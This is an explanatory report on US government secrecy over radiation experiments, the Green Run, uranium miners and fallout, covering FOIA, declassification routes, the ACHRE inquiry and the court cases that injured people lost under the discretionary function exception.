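By that test, the residents' requests at Hanford did best. A child who drank contaminated milk in 1945 was about 40 in 1986 and could still have a doctor examine her thyroid. The 1982 law also led to an answer while many of the people exposed were still alive. The plutonium case did worst. Allen was alive when the newsletter appeared in 1976 and when Markey released the staff report in 1986. The basic fact was public for the last 15 years of his life, but nobody matched his code number to him. Welsome eventually did so from outside. An agency with the original files could presumably have done it sooner if someone there had taken on the job of finding the patients.

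O'Leary's choice brought out the most material in the shortest time, but it came 46 years after the last injection and depended on who held the office. The same discretion exists today. DiMolfetta reported that in mid-2026 President Trump said his acting intelligence director, Bill Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. An official with that freedom could tell injured people the truth in an afternoon, but could also release only what suits the president and would owe the injured no explanation for withholding the rest.

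Delay also made the government's eventual findings less valuable. In 1994 a Seattle research center was conducting a federally funded study of thyroid disease among people who had lived near Hanford as children. Tom Bailie, a farmer there, told ACHRE about a "death mile" where, he said, every family had thyroid problems, handicapped children or cancer. The committee doubted that people like Bailie would believe any federally funded study, however well it was done. Even if the study found that Hanford had not caused some of those illnesses, past secrecy would keep that finding from reassuring them.

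### Asking for records under the Freedom of Information Act

Since the 1960s, the Freedom of Information Act has given anyone the right to request records from a federal agency without explaining why. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. The first exemption protects properly classified information. The third protects information that another statute requires the agency to withhold, and agencies usually rely on it to withhold secret nuclear weapons data.

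Exemption 1 accounted for only 0.21 percent of the exemptions that agencies cited in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). The share is this low mostly because of who files requests. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of them, and very few of those can have concerned weapons programs. Someone asking about a secret program is much more likely to be refused under Exemption 1. An agency can even classify a document after receiving a request for it, if a senior official takes part in the decision and the document meets the usual standards.

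The more common obstacle is the backlog of requests. Agencies are supposed to answer within 20 working days, or 30 in unusual circumstances. At the end of fiscal 2025 they had 339,671 requests past the deadline, 27 percent more than a year earlier. They received a record 1.7 million requests that year, while full-time-equivalent staff fell from about 5,600 to 4,800. The backlog of appeals more than doubled, to 11,652.

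Backlogs have also grown at the two departments that matter most for this history. The Energy Department's rose from 1,629 requests to 2,277 over the same year, and the Pentagon's rose by 42 percent, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet. In August 2025 the Energy Department also moved to clear out old requests by requiring anyone who had filed before October 2024 to write in and confirm they were still interested, according to a Federal News Network roundup, *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025). People do abandon some requests, so the idea is not unreasonable. But Welsome's search took six years, and a requester in her position could now lose her place by missing one notice.

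The Act did work, slowly, for the Green Run and the plutonium patients, but in both cases someone already had a lead. Hanford's neighbors knew the plant existed, and Welsome had found the footnote.

### Requested review and the 25-year rule

A second route, mandatory declassification review, suits people who know which document they want. Under Executive Order 13526, anyone in the United States can ask an agency to reconsider whether a record still needs to be secret. The request must describe the record well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. The agency can decline if it reviewed the same record within the past two years. Records in pending litigation, certain intelligence files and the current president's staff papers are exempt.

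A requester who is denied can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from the main national security departments and the National Archives. In fiscal 2024 the panel ruled on 33 documents, releasing 20 in full and 6 in part and keeping 7 secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office. That record gives requesters good reason to appeal if they can wait. The 33 documents came from 14 appeals, two of them numbered from 2014 and 2015. The panel closed another 44 appeals without a ruling, and about 1,200 were still pending. At that pace, clearing them would take about 20 years even if nobody filed again.

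The panel also does not take cases in the order they arrive. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) found that a small group of researchers dominates the process, and recommended penalties for agencies that fail to hand over records within a reasonable time. Experienced researchers who know the archives will do better in it than a sick person who has never seen a classification marking.

The third route is automatic declassification, which nobody has to request. Records of permanent historical value are declassified on December 31 of the year in which they turn 25, even if no one has reviewed them. A record made today would be declassified at the end of 2051. President Clinton created the system in 1995, too late to help with the Green Run, whose papers turned 25 in 1974.

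Agency heads can exempt information on nine grounds. These cover, among other things, intelligence methods still in use, information that would help with weapons of mass destruction, cryptology, current vulnerabilities of systems, and the application of "state-of-the-art technology" in a US weapon. Exempted records generally open after 50 years, but key design concepts for weapons of mass destruction and the identities of human sources can stay closed longer, and agencies can seek approval to hold other information for 75 years or more. Records that officials judge to have no permanent value can stay secret until their scheduled destruction, so evidence of injury in a shift log or medical file could be destroyed without ever becoming public.

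Fewer records have been released than the rule would suggest. David found in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that later presidents pushed back the deadlines and added grounds for exemption, and that agencies had released relatively few high-level records. Records can also be delayed when they contain information from several agencies, each of which wants its own review. The next big test comes on December 31, 2026, when documents from 2001 reach the deadline. The Public Interest Declassification Board spent much of the past year asking whether agencies were ready for the records on the September 11 attacks.

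Even if the 25-year rule worked perfectly, it would mainly serve historians, because a woman injured by a secret program at 50 would be 75 before she could read about it.

### A ban on hiding mistakes, with nobody to enforce it for the injured

The order bans using secrecy to conceal lawbreaking, error or embarrassment. Officials classified the draft plutonium paper to avoid lawsuits, a reason unrelated to national security, so a ban like this would have covered it.

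Such clear cases are probably rare, because officials seldom write down a bad motive when they can give a respectable one. At Dugway, the fear of public alarm was mixed with the fear of losing a weapons program, and ACHRE conceded that officials could have seen the public's reaction as a security matter. Proving a breach would also require seeing the document and the reasoning behind it.

The director of the Information Security Oversight Office can require an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the executive order on secrecy, though the agency can appeal to the president. Employees can also challenge a marking. In fiscal 2024 the appeals panel received one such challenge, from someone with access to classified information at the National Security Agency. The panel upheld the secrecy but told the agency to mark individual passages more carefully.

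A less familiar provision comes closer to what injured people need. In exceptional cases, an agency head may release information that still meets the test for classification if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the expected damage. No other declassification rule requires this weighing. But the decision belongs to the head of the agency that kept the secret, and the person harmed cannot have a court review it.

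In 1997 a bipartisan commission under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan proposed that Congress pass a classification statute, under which officials could keep a record secret only if there was a demonstrable need. Congress largely ignored the idea, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which now wants lawmakers to take it up again. The institute also proposes that each agency spend an amount equal to 10 percent of its classification costs on declassification, and that the National Archives gain the power to open other agencies' old records.

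### What independence added

Congress once took the decision about disclosure away from the agencies. In 1992, after Oliver Stone's film *JFK* revived suspicion about President Kennedy's assassination, it passed an act creating the Assassination Records Review Board, which worked from 1994 to 1998. The board's five members were private citizens with training in history, archives or law and no ties to the agencies. The president appointed them but could remove them only for cause, and they had their own staff and budget.

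The act also reversed the usual burden of proof. The board presumed that every record should be public, and an agency that wanted to withhold something had to produce "clear and convincing evidence of harm". A general appeal to national security was not enough, and agencies complained that specifying the harm took too much time and money. They could appeal a ruling only to the president, who had to decide personally, and few officials wanted to use up his goodwill on an old cable.

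Over time the board's rulings formed what its members called their "common law". Once agencies knew how the board would treat a recurring item, such as the location of an overseas station or an informant's code name, they began to consent to the release of similar documents, and thousands were released this way. The board also had several agencies meet to review batches of records together, which avoided the usual round of referrals. Public hearings turned up material that no agency search would have found, including papers in private hands.

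The board acknowledged that its timetable was unrealistic and that a ban on hiring current government employees had forced it to wait for new security clearances. The fixed closing date was a bigger problem, because staff left early to find other jobs and uncooperative agencies could try to outlast the board. The board recommended that any successor stay open until Congress and the White House agreed that the work was finished.

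The model has another limit for people harmed by a secret program. Everybody knew that Kennedy had been shot, and earlier investigations had already gathered most of the records into separate collections. A board like this one can force open the files on a known event, but it would have been much less use to a Utah rancher in 1960 who had never heard of radiological weapons. The Kennedy board also began work more than 30 years after the assassination, although nothing in its design required that delay. If Congress had created such a board after Markey's 1986 report and ordered it to find the patients, Allen might have received an answer.

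### Too many secrets, and a machine to sort them

All of these routes depend on agencies reviewing their records, and agencies classify far more than they can ever review. In fiscal 2024 they employed the equivalent of 1,384 people whose main duty was declassification, including 539 who handled freedom-of-information requests and 97 who handled requested reviews. These staff face decades of accumulated paper, much of it wrongly marked. When the Information Security Oversight Office sampled 161 classified documents at five agencies, it found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. Most were paperwork faults, such as a missing list of sources, so the figure does not mean that a third of the documents should have been public. But a missing source list makes it harder for a later reviewer to work out why something was secret.

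The Pentagon alone has a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Lawrence (2026), *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, reports that in October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an AI system to help with it, to begin within six months. The Air Force developed the system, the Automated Classification Management Environment. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions, which until now only specially designated officials could make. In his memorandum, Feinberg blamed the existing procedures for wrong classifications and for slow releases that erode public trust.

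Some evidence already suggests that software can cope with the volume. The State Department began testing AI review of old diplomatic cables in 2022 and had put 450,000 through the process by June 2024. This could be the first approach that keeps up with records that are merely old and routine, which are probably most of them. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both overclassification and mislabeling, but warned that it could also make mistakes faster.

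The harder problem for injured people is that if the system learns to treat the existing guides as correct, it will apply their faults consistently too. Software that followed Albert Holland's 1947 proposal on workers' injury claims would have hidden every claim that involved a secret material, and an inspector would have found no marking errors.

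## What did the inquiry into human radiation experiments find, and what did it change?

The residents and reporters who uncovered the Green Run and the plutonium injections had to ask agencies for records without knowing what existed. ACHRE had a much easier start because, when President Clinton appointed it on January 15, 1994, he ordered the agencies involved to give it any document that might help its inquiry, wherever they kept it and even if it was still secret.

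The committee's fourteen members were private citizens. Thirteen were experts in fields such as bioethics, radiation medicine, epidemiology, history and law, and one represented the general public. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee. It reported to a group of senior officials that included the heads of the departments it was investigating, but it decided for itself how to investigate and what to conclude. Clinton asked the committee to cover experiments on people from 1944, when researchers planned the first experiment of interest, to 1974, when the federal health department adopted rules to protect research subjects. He also asked it to examine intentional releases of radioactive material, such as the Green Run.

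Between April 1994 and July 1995, the committee held sixteen public meetings and heard more than 200 witnesses, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. Its staff and hundreds of federal employees retrieved and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents, and agencies declassified some of the most important ones at its request. In *Taking Stock*, part of an interim report from October 1994, the committee observed that a vast amount of the relevant information was already public but scattered, so secrecy was not necessarily the main obstacle. Injuries can also go undiscovered for decades because unclassified records are forgotten in warehouses.

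The president's order also worked less smoothly than its text suggests. Six months after their first meeting, committee members had only begun to receive security clearances, and agencies had warned that they would refuse some requests for declassification. Agency staff did much of the searching of their own files, and the committee had limited ability to search the CIA's files directly. The CIA concluded that MKULTRA, its secret program of experiments on people, probably had not involved radiation experiments. ACHRE found no evidence to the contrary, but this is weak reassurance because the CIA's director had ordered the MKULTRA files destroyed in 1973.

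### What the records could and could not show

The committee identified nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people and several hundred intentional releases of radiation. For the great majority of the experiments, it found only fragmentary records, usually without the subjects' names or doses. It therefore studied eight kinds of case in depth, including the plutonium injections, research on children and on prisoners, and the intentional releases. These case studies were suited to examining how officials had behaved and why, but they could not show how many of the nearly 4,000 experiments had hurt someone or gone ahead without consent.

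Some gaps in the records were permanent. According to *The Records of Our Past*, a chapter of the final report, staff purged the files of the Atomic Energy Commission's Intelligence Division in the 1970s and as late as 1989, three years after the Hanford documents had exposed the Green Run. Those files probably contained information on intentional releases, so the count of several hundred may well be too low. ACHRE assumed that most such destruction was routine, but it could not always check because agencies had often lost the records of what they destroyed.

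The Department of Veterans Affairs once kept "confidential" files in case veterans made claims over radiation, but neither it nor the Defense and Energy departments could establish what the files had contained.

### How much physical harm the experiments did

Most of the experiments used radioactive tracers, small amounts of radioactive material that doctors follow through the body. ACHRE's *Findings 1-7* concluded that most of these studies probably did no physical harm. ACHRE lacked doses for most of them, so it relied partly on the records of local committees, which had to approve any human use of radioactive material from the commission. The doses seemed similar to those in research today.

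The committee worried most about tracer studies that gave radioactive iodine to children. About 500 subjects in these studies faced an added thyroid cancer risk of at least 1 in 1,000. The risks for the whole group add up to an expected 1.3 extra cases, and more than 90 percent of thyroid cancers are curable, so the studies probably caused no early deaths.

This reassurance does not extend to every kind of experiment, because ACHRE found no evidence of a comparable system for reviewing the risks of external radiation. Some patients who received whole-body radiation developed radiation sickness and died soon afterward, as did some patients treated with radioactive gallium. Their doctors could at least argue that the treatment might help them. The committee could not tell whether radiation had hastened these deaths, because it could not undertake a review of individual medical histories.

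### The uranium miners

The largest death toll that ACHRE documented came from uranium mining, ordinary work, much of it done openly. In 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission offered a guaranteed price for all the uranium ore anyone could mine. Several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work in mines in Arizona, New Mexico, Utah and Colorado. Those who worked underground breathed radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the rock.

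The danger was well known. ACHRE's *The Uranium Miners* traces knowledge of it to 1879, when two researchers identified cancer in the chests of miners in the mountains between Germany and what is now the Czech Republic. They reported that about three-quarters of the miners died of it. When American officials began measuring the air in the western mines, they found more radon than investigators had reported in Europe.

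In 1948 Merril Eisenbud, who was helping to set up a health laboratory in the commission's New York office, recommended writing health requirements into the commission's contracts with mine operators. The same office was already making plants meet limits on beryllium, a toxic metal also used in bombs. Officials in Washington replied that the law gave them no authority over safety in uranium mines. When the New York office insisted, the commission took uranium buying away from it.

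ACHRE thought the essential difference between beryllium and uranium was how quickly people fell ill. Beryllium sickened workers and a plant's neighbors soon after exposure, and newspapers reported it. Uranium miners did not begin to die for more than a decade, and the cause of their deaths was harder to prove.

By 1951 most of the scientific doubt was gone. William Bale and John Harley showed that radon's decay products cling to dust and stay in the lungs, which raised the estimated dose 76-fold, enough to explain the European deaths. The Public Health Service, the federal agency studying the American miners, already knew that their mines were dangerous. But it had no right to enter private mines without permission, so its researchers made an oral agreement with the owners not to warn the miners directly. Duncan Holaday, who directed the study, later testified that "you knew perfectly well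 you were not doing the correct thing". The Service's doctors kept examining the men periodically for more than twenty years.

People who wanted to speak or act met resistance. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute reported that in 1952 his director ordered him, at a commission official's request, to cut the European cancer figures from a talk to Colorado doctors. At a closed meeting in 1956, a commission official said the tentative plan was to "sit tight" and leave the matter to the states. Eisenbud answered that the government should pay for ventilation, because the industry would not exist if the government did not need uranium.

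The first federal warning that ACHRE could find was a 1959 pamphlet, which mentioned lung cancer but not how likely it was. The government did not set an enforceable radon limit for all the mines that supplied it until 1967. By 1990, lung cancer had killed 410 of the 4,100 miners in the main study group, compared with the roughly 75 deaths that would have been expected.

ACHRE found no evidence that officials had relied on national security when they decided against ventilation. A federal judge who heard the miners' case in the 1980s said the Public Health Service had kept silent because it feared that miners would quit and interrupt uranium production. The committee doubted that safer mines would have produced less, since ventilation was relatively cheap and better conditions might have attracted workers. However, a Colorado mining official reportedly said in 1960 that 98 percent of the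 mines would have to suspend work to meet one proposed limit. Even if strict limits were too expensive, the government could still have told the miners what they were breathing.

The committee's members disagreed about the bargain with the mine owners. Some thought the Service should have refused it, even if that meant losing the study. Others would have accepted it and then warned the miners anyway once the danger was clear. A regulation in force from 1951 would have allowed the warning, because it let the surgeon general release confidential information to prevent a grave danger to public health, but the Service did not use it.

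### Why officials kept secrets

Officials withheld a warning from the miners without classifying anything, but they did classify records of the experiments, and sometimes recorded why. In a 1947 memo, which the committee released in December 1994, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to mark such work secret. According to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994), officials had said for decades that they kept such secrets only to protect national security.

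ACHRE found that officials withheld information from the public out of two different fears. Some feared that people would misunderstand the information and overreact. Others feared that people would understand it and react in ways that undermined programs the officials thought essential. The second fear is harder to defend, because acting on it leaves the people most affected by a program with the least say in it.

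Officials kept even the rules on consent from most of the people those rules affected. In 1947 the commission's general manager wrote that researchers must obtain "informed consent in writing" before giving patients substances known or suspected to be harmful. The commission seems to have barely circulated this requirement, even among its own researchers. That same year its medical review board, also in secret, made informed consent a condition for declassifying an experiment. The commission apparently then used this condition to keep secret some experiments that doctors had done without consent.

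In February 1953, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson similarly issued a Top Secret memorandum requiring subjects' consent in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. This was the consent requirement of the Nuremberg Code, the ethical standard that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. The Army issued an unclassified version four months later, but ACHRE found that researchers followed the rule in some bomb-test experiments and not in others.

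Officials told participants in discussions of defense-related medical research that the information was not classified but that they should keep it from the press and public. Researchers who collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout used a cover story. ACHRE found it easier to document public relations than national security as a reason for that secrecy, and in 1995 the surviving participants struggled to reconstruct a security reason. As late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the plutonium injections, when Elmer Allen and some of his doctors' other subjects might still have benefited from knowing them.

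ACHRE thought some of the secrecy was justified, and it found that since about 1950 the government had rarely classified the existence of a radiation experiment on people.

### Distrust as an injury

The committee suggested that the greatest harm from the experiments and intentional releases might be the distrust they left behind. *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) quotes the committee's view that the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the harm from the initial secrecy and the later failure to deal honestly with the public.

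That judgment is plausible for the Green Run, where the dose was small and the deception lasted decades. It does not fit the miners, whose deaths the committee counted separately. It is also hard to test, because ACHRE had no measure of distrust to compare with the physical harm, and missing records made the physical harm uncertain too. Still, if deception is itself an injury, the government may owe something to people it never made ill.

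### Apology and payment

ACHRE followed that reasoning in its 18 recommendations. In 1997 the Clinton administration responded with *Building Public Trust*, which reported that the government had adopted most of them.

The committee reserved its strongest remedy, a personal apology and money, for two groups. The first was people who had lost the chance to seek redress because the government hid information from them to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits. They did not need to show physical injury. The committee called such concealment an assault on the rule of law as well as on the person, and thought the families should be paid for that reason. This group included the 18 plutonium patients and 52 unidentified people in other experiments. The second group was people physically injured by an experiment that offered them no medical benefit, or in which doctors had presented a controversial treatment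 as standard.

The government agreed to pay in both kinds of case. By the time of its reply, it had settled with the 16 families of plutonium patients who had come forward. *Building Public Trust* does not give the amounts. The 52 others remained unidentified, so their families received nothing. For new claims, the Justice Department planned to use the ordinary procedure for injury claims against the government, with mediation where appropriate.

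Clinton apologized on behalf of the nation when he accepted the final report on October 3, 1995, and Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary apologized in some individual settlements. The administration decided that the president's general apology was enough for most subjects. This was much less than the personal apologies ACHRE had proposed, although the government could not have sent those to subjects whose names were never recorded.

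Clinton's apology came on the day of the verdict in the O.J. Simpson murder trial, which dominated the news. More than 200,000 service members had taken part in the bomb tests, but according to *How the O.J. Simpson Verdict Overshadowed a Watershed Moment for Atomic Veterans*, very few of these veterans saw the apology or realized that they were now free to talk about what they had been through.

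### Was the committee too lenient?

The sharpest criticism of ACHRE concerned its conclusion that there were no subjects whom the government should find and warn to protect their health. To qualify for a warning, a person had to face an added lifetime risk of fatal cancer of at least 1 in 1,000 and a more than 10 percent increase in risk for the organ concerned. Early detection also had to offer a medical benefit that outweighed its risks. The committee acknowledged that it had chosen the level of risk arbitrarily.

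Former subjects and their families objected at a public workshop in February 1996. According to the Clinton administration's summary of their views, many wanted the government to notify everyone it had wronged, whether or not it had hurt them, and to pay for care from doctors they chose themselves. Many did not trust the government to decide honestly who needed to know.

ACHRE argued that notifying subjects can cause anxiety, stigma and expense without improving anyone's health. The administration mostly agreed, and added that it lacked subjects' names for most experiments and had no right to see many hospital records. But it went further than the committee and said it would also notify identified subjects who asked, those who probably qualified for compensation, and, in some cases, those whose risk was uncertain enough to need investigation.

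By December 1996 the Energy Department had answered more than 20,000 requests for information and researched 3,000 individual cases. Still, the critics had the stronger argument where the government already had a person's name, because a phone line helps only those who suspect something, and a patient whose doctors had never mentioned an experiment had little reason to call. The Institute of Medicine took a more generous view of notification when it reviewed a 1950s Air Force study that gave radioactive iodine to Alaska Natives. Like ACHRE, it found no evidence of lifetime risk, but it recommended notifying those who had taken part as children, as a precaution.

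The committee also set a strict standard for apologies. If an experiment had injured people, the committee presumed that they might not have given proper consent. If they were unharmed, it required evidence from that particular experiment that they had not consented or that researchers had selected them unjustly. Among the experiments it studied in depth, it found enough such evidence only for children at the Fernald School in Massachusetts. The committee admitted that many other people probably deserved an apology. Its rule put them at a disadvantage because the government and its researchers had failed to keep records.

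In its reply, the administration offered less to subjects of future research. ACHRE had asked the government to consider a system for compensating anyone injured by federally funded research. The administration declined to propose one. It argued that there was no finding that many modern subjects were unfairly going without payment, and that the prospect of lawsuits gave researchers a strong incentive to be careful. That incentive is much weaker in secret research, where an injured person may never learn enough to sue.

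The administration accepted that the 1990 law compensating uranium miners shortchanged them. Its proposed changes included letting miners qualify by time spent underground instead of by radon measurements, which often did not exist.

### Records and secret releases

ACHRE wanted agencies to keep permanent copies of every notice recording the destruction of documents. In *Openness in Government*, the first part of its reply, the administration called this impractical because of the volume of routine paper. It ordered agencies to permanently keep only the records of classified experiments on people. This narrower rule seems sensible, but it would not have saved the Intelligence Division's files, because a release into the air was not formally an experiment on anyone.

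The bigger disagreement was over future releases. ACHRE concluded that events like the Green Run could still happen in secret under the environmental laws of 1995. It recommended that no secret release go ahead without approval from an independent panel of security-cleared experts and citizens from outside government. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had kept no records of the releases it reviewed in secret, and ACHRE wanted it to keep permanent records of such reviews and report to Congress.

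The government accepted the recommendation on records but rejected the proposed panel. It argued that the EPA already had enforcement powers that would be hard to reproduce in a new body dealing only with extremely rare events, and that another body would add bureaucracy without necessarily protecting the public better. It promised to keep a permanent EPA file and to give Congress information "on request". Providing information on request is weaker than reporting regularly because Congress has to know enough to ask.

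The point about enforcement is partly right, but the EPA checks whether a release complies with environmental law, whereas ACHRE wanted the panel to ask beforehand whether the release was necessary. A panel that met once a decade might have been inefficient as a regulator but still helped prevent unnecessary releases.

### Did the rules on secret research change?

ACHRE thought classified research on people should be rare but not banned. It recommended requiring informed consent for all such research, with no exceptions. Researchers would also have to tell subjects which agency was paying and that the work was classified, keep permanent records, and get approval from an independent panel whose members had security clearances and came from outside government.

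Clinton responded with a memorandum on March 27, 1997, published in the Federal Register as *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997). It directed agencies to propose changes to the Common Rule, the federal policy that has governed most government research on people since 1991. The changes would forbid any waiver of consent in classified research. Researchers would have to tell participants that a project was classified and which agency sponsored it, though an agency head could withhold the agency's name in a minimal-risk study if disclosing it might compromise intelligence sources or methods.

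The memorandum relied on the existing institutional review boards, the local committees that approve research on people, instead of an independent panel. Each board reviewing classified work would need at least one nongovernmental member with a clearance. Any member who opposed a project could appeal to the head of the sponsoring agency and then to the White House science adviser's office, whose director could reject the project or convene a board made up entirely of nongovernmental members. A single dissenter would therefore have more power than one on ACHRE's proposed panel. But if no member objected, no independent panel would review the project.

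Some of the orders did not depend on new rules. An agency head had to approve each classified project personally. Agencies had to report every year how many such projects they had and how many people took part, and the White House science office was to publish the totals. Congress and reporters would have known from the totals that there was something to ask about, although subjects would not have learned that they were part of a project.

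In *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997), Clinton recalled his promise that the committee's report would not "be left on the shelf to gather dust". But the consent and review changes were only proposals, and agencies had a year to turn them into final rules after considering public comments. It is unclear whether they did. If they did not, the memorandum should have barred them from all classified research on people after March 27, 1998. However, a person used in such research could not have sued under the memorandum, because it created no right enforceable in court.

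## Why did people harmed by secret programs lose in court?

Atomic Energy Commission officials hid records of human experiments in 1947 partly because they feared lawsuits. Ranchers and families downwind of the Nevada bomb tests, soldiers who took part in the tests, and uranium miners all later sued the government, but none of the main suits ended in a lasting judgment against it.

People harmed by secret programs lost partly because of rules that apply to every suit against the United States. Under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the government for damages unless Congress consents. Congress gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' negligence much as a private person would be. Under the act, a judge decides the case without a jury, and the claim must reach the agency within two years.

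The Act's most important exception here is the discretionary function exception. It bars suits over officials' policy judgments, even careless ones, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused".

### The ranchers' sheep

In the spring of 1953, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded eleven atomic devices in Nevada, and the wind carried fallout from two of them over sheep herds grazing as far as 160 miles away. Judge A. Sherman Christensen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah put the number of sheep in the area at 11,710 in *Bulloch v. United States* (1982). That spring and summer, 1,420 lambing ewes and 2,970 new lambs died. The commission investigated and announced in January 1954 that radiation was not the cause.

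The ranchers sued in 1955 and at first did better than most later plaintiffs. Christensen refused to dismiss the case under the discretionary function exception, because the government might still be liable for how it had carried out the tests. After a trial in 1956, he concluded that the government had monitored the tests negligently, since it had neither tried to locate the herds nor warned the herders. But the ranchers lost on the one remaining question, which was what had killed the sheep. Nearly all the experts sided with the government, and two of the three who had originally blamed radiation seemed to have changed their minds.

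Congressional hearings in 1979 brought out previously classified documents, and the ranchers asked the same judge, Christensen, to reopen the case. After hearing four days of evidence in May 1982, he found that the government had deceived him.

The most important evidence missing from the first trial was a Hanford study in which scientists fed radioactive iodine to pregnant ewes. In one group of nine lambs, four were stillborn and the other five weighed about half as much as lambs in other groups. A government veterinarian had described the Utah lambs in nearly the same terms. The commission's staff knew about the study, but in their report to the ranchers and the court they mentioned it only in footnotes and stated that the Utah sheep showed none of the damage seen in the experiments.

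Christensen also found that officials had pressured witnesses. Bernard Trum, an Army veterinarian who helped prepare the defense, sent his colleague R. E. Thompsett a "model" letter withdrawing Thompsett's opinion that radiation had contributed to the deaths. Thompsett signed it with minor changes. When the ranchers asked in writing whether anyone involved in the investigation had disagreed with its report, the government replied that it knew of nobody "who now disagrees". The judge called this answer intentionally evasive and untrue. He found no broad conspiracy and no motive beyond protecting the tests, but concluded that at least one government lawyer had knowingly helped to hide facts from him. He ordered a new trial.

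In *Bulloch v. United States* (1985), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Utah and nearby states, overruled the trial judge by five votes to two and denied the ranchers a new trial. The majority held that the ranchers had had access to all the data at the first trial and had chosen what to use. It also accepted the experts' explanation that they had not compared the lambs because the Hanford ewes had developed damaged thyroids and the Utah ewes had not. It defined fraud on the court narrowly, as corruption of the court itself, and counted the 25-year wait against the ranchers, who had already alleged a cover-up in 1956.

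Judge Monroe McKay dissented. He thought the court should ask whether the government had tried to make the information hard to find, even if a more diligent lawyer might have found it. His argument seems stronger on this point, because Christensen was best placed to know how the lamb study would have affected his own verdict. But the ranchers might well have lost again. Experts who recalculated the radiation doses for the 1982 hearing disagreed with each other, and no court ever weighed the lamb study against the thyroid evidence.

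The government had investigated the deaths, run the experiments and employed most of the experts, so the ranchers had to prove what killed their sheep with information from the party they were suing. The government won this case without having to invoke secrecy in court.

### The fallout victims

The hearings also led to a much larger suit over cancers among residents of southern Utah and nearby parts of Arizona and Nevada. Plaintiffs began to sue in August 1979 and eventually numbered 1,192. A federal task force looking for a middle ground had concluded unanimously, according to the journalist Susan Stranaham, that fallout had probably caused a small number of illnesses and deaths "for which the government should accept responsibility". The White House disbanded the task force, and the government prepared to fight the suit.

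In *Allen v. United States* (1984), Judge Bruce Jenkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah decided 24 test claims after a three-month trial. He first had to settle whether the plaintiffs had sued in time. The government argued that they should have known by 1977 that fallout had made them ill, but it also argued that science still could not show this. Jenkins pointed out that the government was expecting the plaintiffs to have known something it said could not be known.

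Jenkins ruled that the two-year clock starts when a person knows, or reasonably should know, of both the injury and its cause, and that suspicion is not enough. Someone with a pellet in the eye knows at once that he is injured and can look for whoever fired it, but a person who develops leukemia years after a test has to identify a human cause before she can call her illness an injury. Many of the facts she needed to do so were in classified files, and parts of the exhibits in Jenkins's court were still blacked out.

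Jenkins found the government negligent because it had not adequately warned people of the long-term risks, had not measured how much fallout individuals received, and had not told them about cheap, well-known ways to reduce their exposure. Ten of the 24 test plaintiffs won. According to Time, they included every plaintiff whose case involved leukemia. Jenkins awarded about $2.66 million in nine of the cases. The tenth plaintiff, Norma Jean Pollitt, died before he set an amount. In the other 14 cases, he found too little evidence that the government's negligence had caused the illness.

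Jenkins had ruled that the discretionary function exception protected high-level decisions to hold tests, but not the work of the lower-level staff who ran the safety program. A few weeks later, the Supreme Court rejected that kind of distinction in *Varig Airlines*, a case about aircraft inspections. It held that whether the exception applies depends on the nature of the decision, not the rank of the person who makes it.

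The Tenth Circuit appeals court then threw out all nine final awards in *Allen v. United States* (1987). Congress had told the commission to protect public health but had left it to decide how. The commission had adopted a safety plan and an information plan for each series of tests, and the plaintiffs had not shown that staff disobeyed a specific instruction in them. The plaintiffs were essentially arguing that the government could have made better plans, and the judges replied, "This is probably correct, but it is insufficient." The Supreme Court declined to hear the case (LSU, *Atomic Fallout Cases*).

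McKay, who had dissented in the sheep case, felt bound to agree this time. But he wrote that the Act was now "largely a false promise" for anything more serious than minor car accidents and perhaps some medical malpractice. He thought it unfair that a few cancer victims should bear the costs of a program that had benefited everyone, and he said only Congress could fix this. Three years later, Congress passed a compensation law.

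### Why a failure to warn counted as policy

The Supreme Court set out the exception's present two-part test in 1988 in *Berkovitz*, a case about a polio vaccine that had infected a baby. A court first asks whether the official had any choice. If a statute, regulation or policy required a specific action and the official did not take it, the exception does not apply. If the official had a choice, the court then asks whether it was the kind of judgment the exception exists to protect. The Tenth Circuit (1997) explained that the choice must be based on considerations of public policy, because the exception is meant to stop judges from second-guessing social, economic and political decisions through damages suits.

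In *Allen*, McKay counted the choices behind the commission's silence as policy choices, even though telling people to keep children off the grass costs almost nothing. These choices included how to inform residents without alarming them, how to spend limited money on monitoring, and where to send a limited number of staff.

The first item on that list is troubling because ACHRE found that officials often kept radiation secrets for fear of how the public would react. The trial court had likewise cited a decision not to test milk because testing might arouse public concern. Avoiding alarm was one of the commission's worst reasons for keeping quiet, yet in court it helped make the government immune from liability for its silence.

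A failure to warn can count as discretionary even if officials had no reason for it. The appeals court considered it irrelevant whether the failure was deliberate or an oversight. In *Kiehn v. United States* (1993), which concerned a fall in a national monument, the Tenth Circuit held that a decision is no less discretionary because an official failed to consider critical aspects of it. A federal court in Colorado applied that rule again in 2025.

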